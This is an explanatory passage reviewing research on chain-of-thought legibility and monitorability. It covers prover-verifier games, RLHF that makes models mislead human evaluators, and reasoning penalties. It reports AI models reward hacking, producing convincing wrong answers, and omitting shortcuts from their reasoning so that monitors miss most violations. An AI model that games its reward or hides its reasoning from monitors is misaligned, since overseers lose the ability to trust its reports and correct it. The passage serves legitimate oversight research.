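Another way to measure legibility is to have a capable model grade the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions for such a grader. The grader scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer. The instructions include graded examples for a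 question, written in English, about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Works through the same sum without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Gives only √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Explains everything, but in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

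When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated five models on difficult problems they had solved, all five scored above 95 percent of the maximum for both legibility and coverage. GPT-OSS-120B got 99.7 percent for legibility and 96.7 percent for coverage, and DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2 and 98.1. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore almost perfectly legible to a strong rater, but it helped small models less than nearly any other model in Roytburg's study did.

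These results are compatible because the tests were different. The rater saw all of the reasoning, while the small readers mostly saw part of it. The rater is also far more capable, and as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, its own ability determines which steps it thinks a writer may leave out. If a solution goes straight from "the legs are 3 and 4" to "so the longest side is 5", Gemini may consider the missing step trivial, but Llama-3.2-1B may need it. DeepSeek-R1 does score higher than GPT-OSS-120B on both coverage and transfer utility, though its lead on coverage is only a point or two.

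The rater was designed to warn developers if a model's reasoning starts turning into gibberish, and it can do that. Legibility scores fell sharply when the researchers encoded or scrambled chains of thought, and coverage fell when they deleted important steps. But when two fluent models both score this close to the maximum, their scores are little help in judging which one a weak reader would find easier. Transfer utility separates them better, though it also mixes clarity with length, early answers and problem difficulty.

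### What people find readable

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate the legibility of different kinds of reasoning, then compared the ratings with how useful each kind was for training. The questions were about overlapping dates. One lists a man's jobs with their years and asks where else he was employed while he worked at Haigazian University. To answer it, a model has to find the other job whose dates cover 1965 to 1966.

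The researchers trained four small models on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought, GPT-4o-mini's short summaries of them, explanations by GPT-4o-mini, and two-step reasoning from a program that named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact. Separately, 100 people each rated five examples of one kind of reasoning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), by the same three researchers, gives the full ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

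| Kind of reasoning | Helped me understand the conclusion | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Two steps from a program | 4.86 | 2.31 |

People found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning the hardest to follow, yet three of the four models were most accurate after training on it. Reasoning generated by a program was the easiest for people to follow but the least useful for training the models. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately from the reasoning they use for training.

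This supports the idea that a clear explanation for a person may be poor training material for a model, but it doesn't show that readability itself caused the harm. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was also much longer, so the models that copied it learned to do more work before answering. Zhao and colleagues' models also got worse after copying brief but correct solutions. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment didn't measure whether DeepSeek-R1 would lose accuracy by writing more clearly, because only the models learning from it changed.

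The companion paper also casts doubt on how much small models use the readable content. The researchers changed the two-step reasoning to name the wrong kind of overlap and quote an irrelevant fact, but kept the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B got 63.9 percent of answers right after training on this false reasoning, compared with 52.9 percent for correct reasoning and 60.3 percent for answers alone. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, false reasoning did worst, at 79.3 percent against 82.0 and 82.9 for the other two methods. On questions from web searches, correct reasoning beat false reasoning by about five or six points in both models tested. Correct, readable steps helped in some cases, but a model could also learn to give right answers after false steps.

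### Gibberish from an accurate model

If accurate models often reasoned in gibberish, that would be the strongest sign that a model can be accurate without being legible. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that DeepSeek-R1 did this on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o gave its reasoning an average illegibility grade of 4.30, and some passages were unintelligible.

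The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting the model for Jose had set it up badly. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code and 100 questions but a different hosting company.

| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts graded 7 or worse | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
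| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions where the first host's copy had been least legible, that copy was wrong 78 percent of the time, and the second host's copy was wrong 48 percent of the time. The gibberish therefore looks like a symptom of a damaged model rather than a more efficient way of thinking. Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper had made some claims without good evidence.

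The rerun doesn't show that legible reasoning makes a model more accurate either, since a faulty set-up could make the reasoning less legible and the answers less accurate without one causing the other. Jose also cites another test in the paper, where a model attempted each of 100 questions 100 times and its more legible attempts were hardly more likely to be right overall. Illegible reasoning might still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

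### The newest models

Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The evidence on those models comes mostly from the developers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra substantially less monitorable than earlier models, which means that a monitor reading its reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors but its reasoning is still legible.

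A model can thus write readable sentences while doing more of its reasoning outside them. A legibility rating would not detect this if the sentences were clear, but a small model reading them might get stuck where the written reasoning leaves something out. Davies and Bearman also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define and measure legibility differently, so we can't yet tell from their figures whether the most accurate of these models is the hardest to follow. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the full reasoning, which would also let researchers measure transfer utility.

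## How do a model's mistakes change when it must satisfy a weaker judge?

A model's wrong answers are either visible mistakes, which the judge rejects, or hidden mistakes, which the judge accepts. Training the model to satisfy the judge can change the number of each, much as explaining led people in the vehicle experiment to make fewer mistakes about climate and more about colour.

Let c be the share of the model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then:

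approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Approval rises if the model is right more often, but also if the judge accepts more of the wrong answers. The figures below are invented and cover 100 answers. At first the judge accepts 70 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Visible mistakes | Hidden mistakes | Answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
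| After training, if the model is right more often | 83 | 10 | 7 | 65 |
| After training, if its mistakes are more convincing | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 |

A reward based only on approval is the same in the last two rows. If the reward also depends on an answer key, so that a convincing wrong answer gets no reward, the model can increase its reward only by being right more often or by making its right answers easier for the judge to accept.

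### Judging a model trained only to be right

Mistakes can become harder to spot even when training involves no judge. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to decide whether solutions to grade-school problems were correct, with 45 seconds for each. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained heavily for correctness as when judging those from a less heavily trained one. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

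These figures don't separate accepting wrong solutions from rejecting right ones. The model's later solutions were largely unintelligible, so people may have been confused more often than persuaded. The difference matters because a reader who knows she is confused can ask for more time or a second opinion, while a convinced reader has no reason to.

### Mistakes that get past an improving judge

In its prover-verifier game, OpenAI repeatedly retrained the verifier on the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, so the later solutions show what kinds of mistakes still get through after the verifier has learned to catch the earlier ones.

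Two wrong solutions to the problem about the age of Shawna's father, who is 45, show the change. In round 1, the prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then gives 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to check it against the wording of the problem to find the mistake.

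The number of flaws also fell. An early solution to a problem about exam times has three arithmetic errors, giving 45 + 90 as 110, 3 × 60 as 150 and 150 − 110 as 33. A later solution, to a problem about two people sharing the cost of paint, has only one, giving 1150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, in the solution the two buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays 100 dollars instead of 75.

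Kirchner and colleagues measured this across many solutions by having GPT-4 rate small portions of each one. The average rating rose from round to round, but the worst portion of a wrong solution still scored very low. The later wrong solutions were mostly sound apart from one bad step, which a capable model could still find.

It is less certain that people found these flaws harder to spot. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue could have caused some or all of it.

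The sneaky prover made these mistakes because the researchers rewarded it for them. The helpful prover trained against the same verifier but lost reward when its wrong answers were convincing. People could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's. That finding comes from the main study with 75 people, so the pilot's flaws don't affect it.

### When the judge's score is the only reward

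In the version of OpenAI's game where the verifier's score was the only reward, the prover's accuracy peaked and then collapsed, even though the prover was still training to raise its score. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when accuracy fell below 20 percent.

The verifier in this experiment had learned from an answer key. Between rounds, the researchers retrained it on right and wrong solutions from every stage of the prover's training. This generally delayed the next collapse, and with some medium-sized verifiers the prover eventually stopped collapsing within the 8,000 training steps allowed. But during each round the verifier stayed fixed while the prover kept changing, and the reward depended only on the verifier's assessment. A judge that has learned from correct answers can therefore still reward wrong ones if the model trains against it long enough to find its weaknesses.

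The same kind of judge can do well when it only has to choose among solutions. In the main game, Kirchner and colleagues gave each round's verifier sets of solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. Verifiers from later rounds chose correctly more often. The solutions were already written, so the prover could not adapt them to the verifier's weaknesses. Selecting answers with a judge is therefore safer than training the model on that judge's scores, though a large enough set of answers may still include one that exploits the judge.

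Training on the verifier's score did not clearly help human readers either. People were no better at judging solutions from later rounds than from earlier ones, but this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

### Training on human approval

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of a model's responses, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

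The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters. One read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. They trained the first model twice, once with a reward that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and once with a reward that imitated general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same for the second model. They noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

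People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| What the reward imitated | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments about passages | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
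| Preferences between chatbot responses | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple tests of programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. If we assume correctness did not change at all, we can estimate how many more wrong answers evaluators accepted. Each additional wrong answer they accept raises both approval and errors by one, while each additional right answer raises approval by one and lowers errors by one. Half the sum of the changes in approval and errors is therefore the increase in accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers. That increase is 10.8, 8.4 and about 14 percentage points for the three rewards. With the second and third rewards, it accounts for nearly all of the rise in approval. With the first, it is larger than the 6-point rise in approval, because people also seem to have accepted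 fewer right answers. People judging the model trained with that reward made errors 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were more complicated and less likely to contain the mistakes that people look for first. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program, but it passed every test that the evaluator wrote. When the trained model answered questions about passages, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

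For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct answers. The models gave more correct answers, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the approval rewards. People were often unsure about answers about passages, because the model had not been trained to argue well. When people judged programs, their confidence became a better guide to whether the program worked. The researchers also take the rise in correctness as a sign that their training software worked properly.

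This comparison is the best evidence here that the choice of reward determines what happens to the mistakes, but it covers only 160 of the 250 questions in each main test, and both models are small. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers who were weak judges mainly because they were short of time. The correct answers about the passages came from people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less able evaluators, so their results don't show that a less knowledgeable judge would have let more mistakes through.

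### A penalty on written reasoning

Judges can also read a model's reasoning, which can expose reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of the more capable o3-mini for reward hacking.

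Penalising a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can make it less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

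According to the company's findings, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common during training. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged the training by how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have thought it was a success.

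In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty, rather than further training alone, made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as one reason it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

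A little pressure from a monitor may be useful. *CoT Monitoring* found that including the monitor in the reward made models more capable and better behaved when researchers trained them only lightly against it. But Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list *CoT Monitoring* among several studies in which pressure from a monitor made reasoning less revealing. The pattern resembles what happened with the verifier's score, where accuracy peaked before it collapsed.

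The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has made mistakes similar to Google's with its models' chains of thought. The post warns that, as a result, researchers may miss bad behaviour or wrongly conclude that it was unintentional.

### Readable reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

Yan and Hewitt found that reasoning can fail to reveal a shortcut even when no one penalises it. They trained three models on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions.

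| What the model was supposed to do | What earned the reward | How often the trained models did what earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Give equal scores to two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the response from a Gemini model | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% |

On average, the models broke the instructions in 87 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for models trained with the correct reward. A second model monitored their reasoning for violations and caught only 18 percent of them. On the first task, a model might reason about how to stay within the word limit and then write three times as many words as allowed. On the second, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. On the third, the reasoning sometimes shrank to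 phrases such as "Output code", which contained nothing the monitor could use.

The reward in these experiments depended only on the output, not on anyone's impression of the answer or the reasoning, so the study doesn't show what happens when a judge is easily impressed. It does show that a person or model can find a chain of thought clear and sensible even when the answer that follows doesn't match it.

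A stronger judge helped only a little because the reasoning so often left out the shortcut. Even a more capable reader can't check a draft program that doesn't appear in the reasoning. When Yan and Hewitt replaced their weaker monitor with a more capable one, average performance rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on their two measures, which run from 0 to 1. The stronger monitor did no better at comparing responses.

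They then trained new models to state what the reward favoured. The monitor caught 85 percent of violations instead of 18 percent, but the models still broke the instructions 79 percent of the time, down from 87. Most of that small drop came from one model on the word-limit task. The training made mistakes easier to detect but removed few of them. It also caused more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially when those models were comparing responses.
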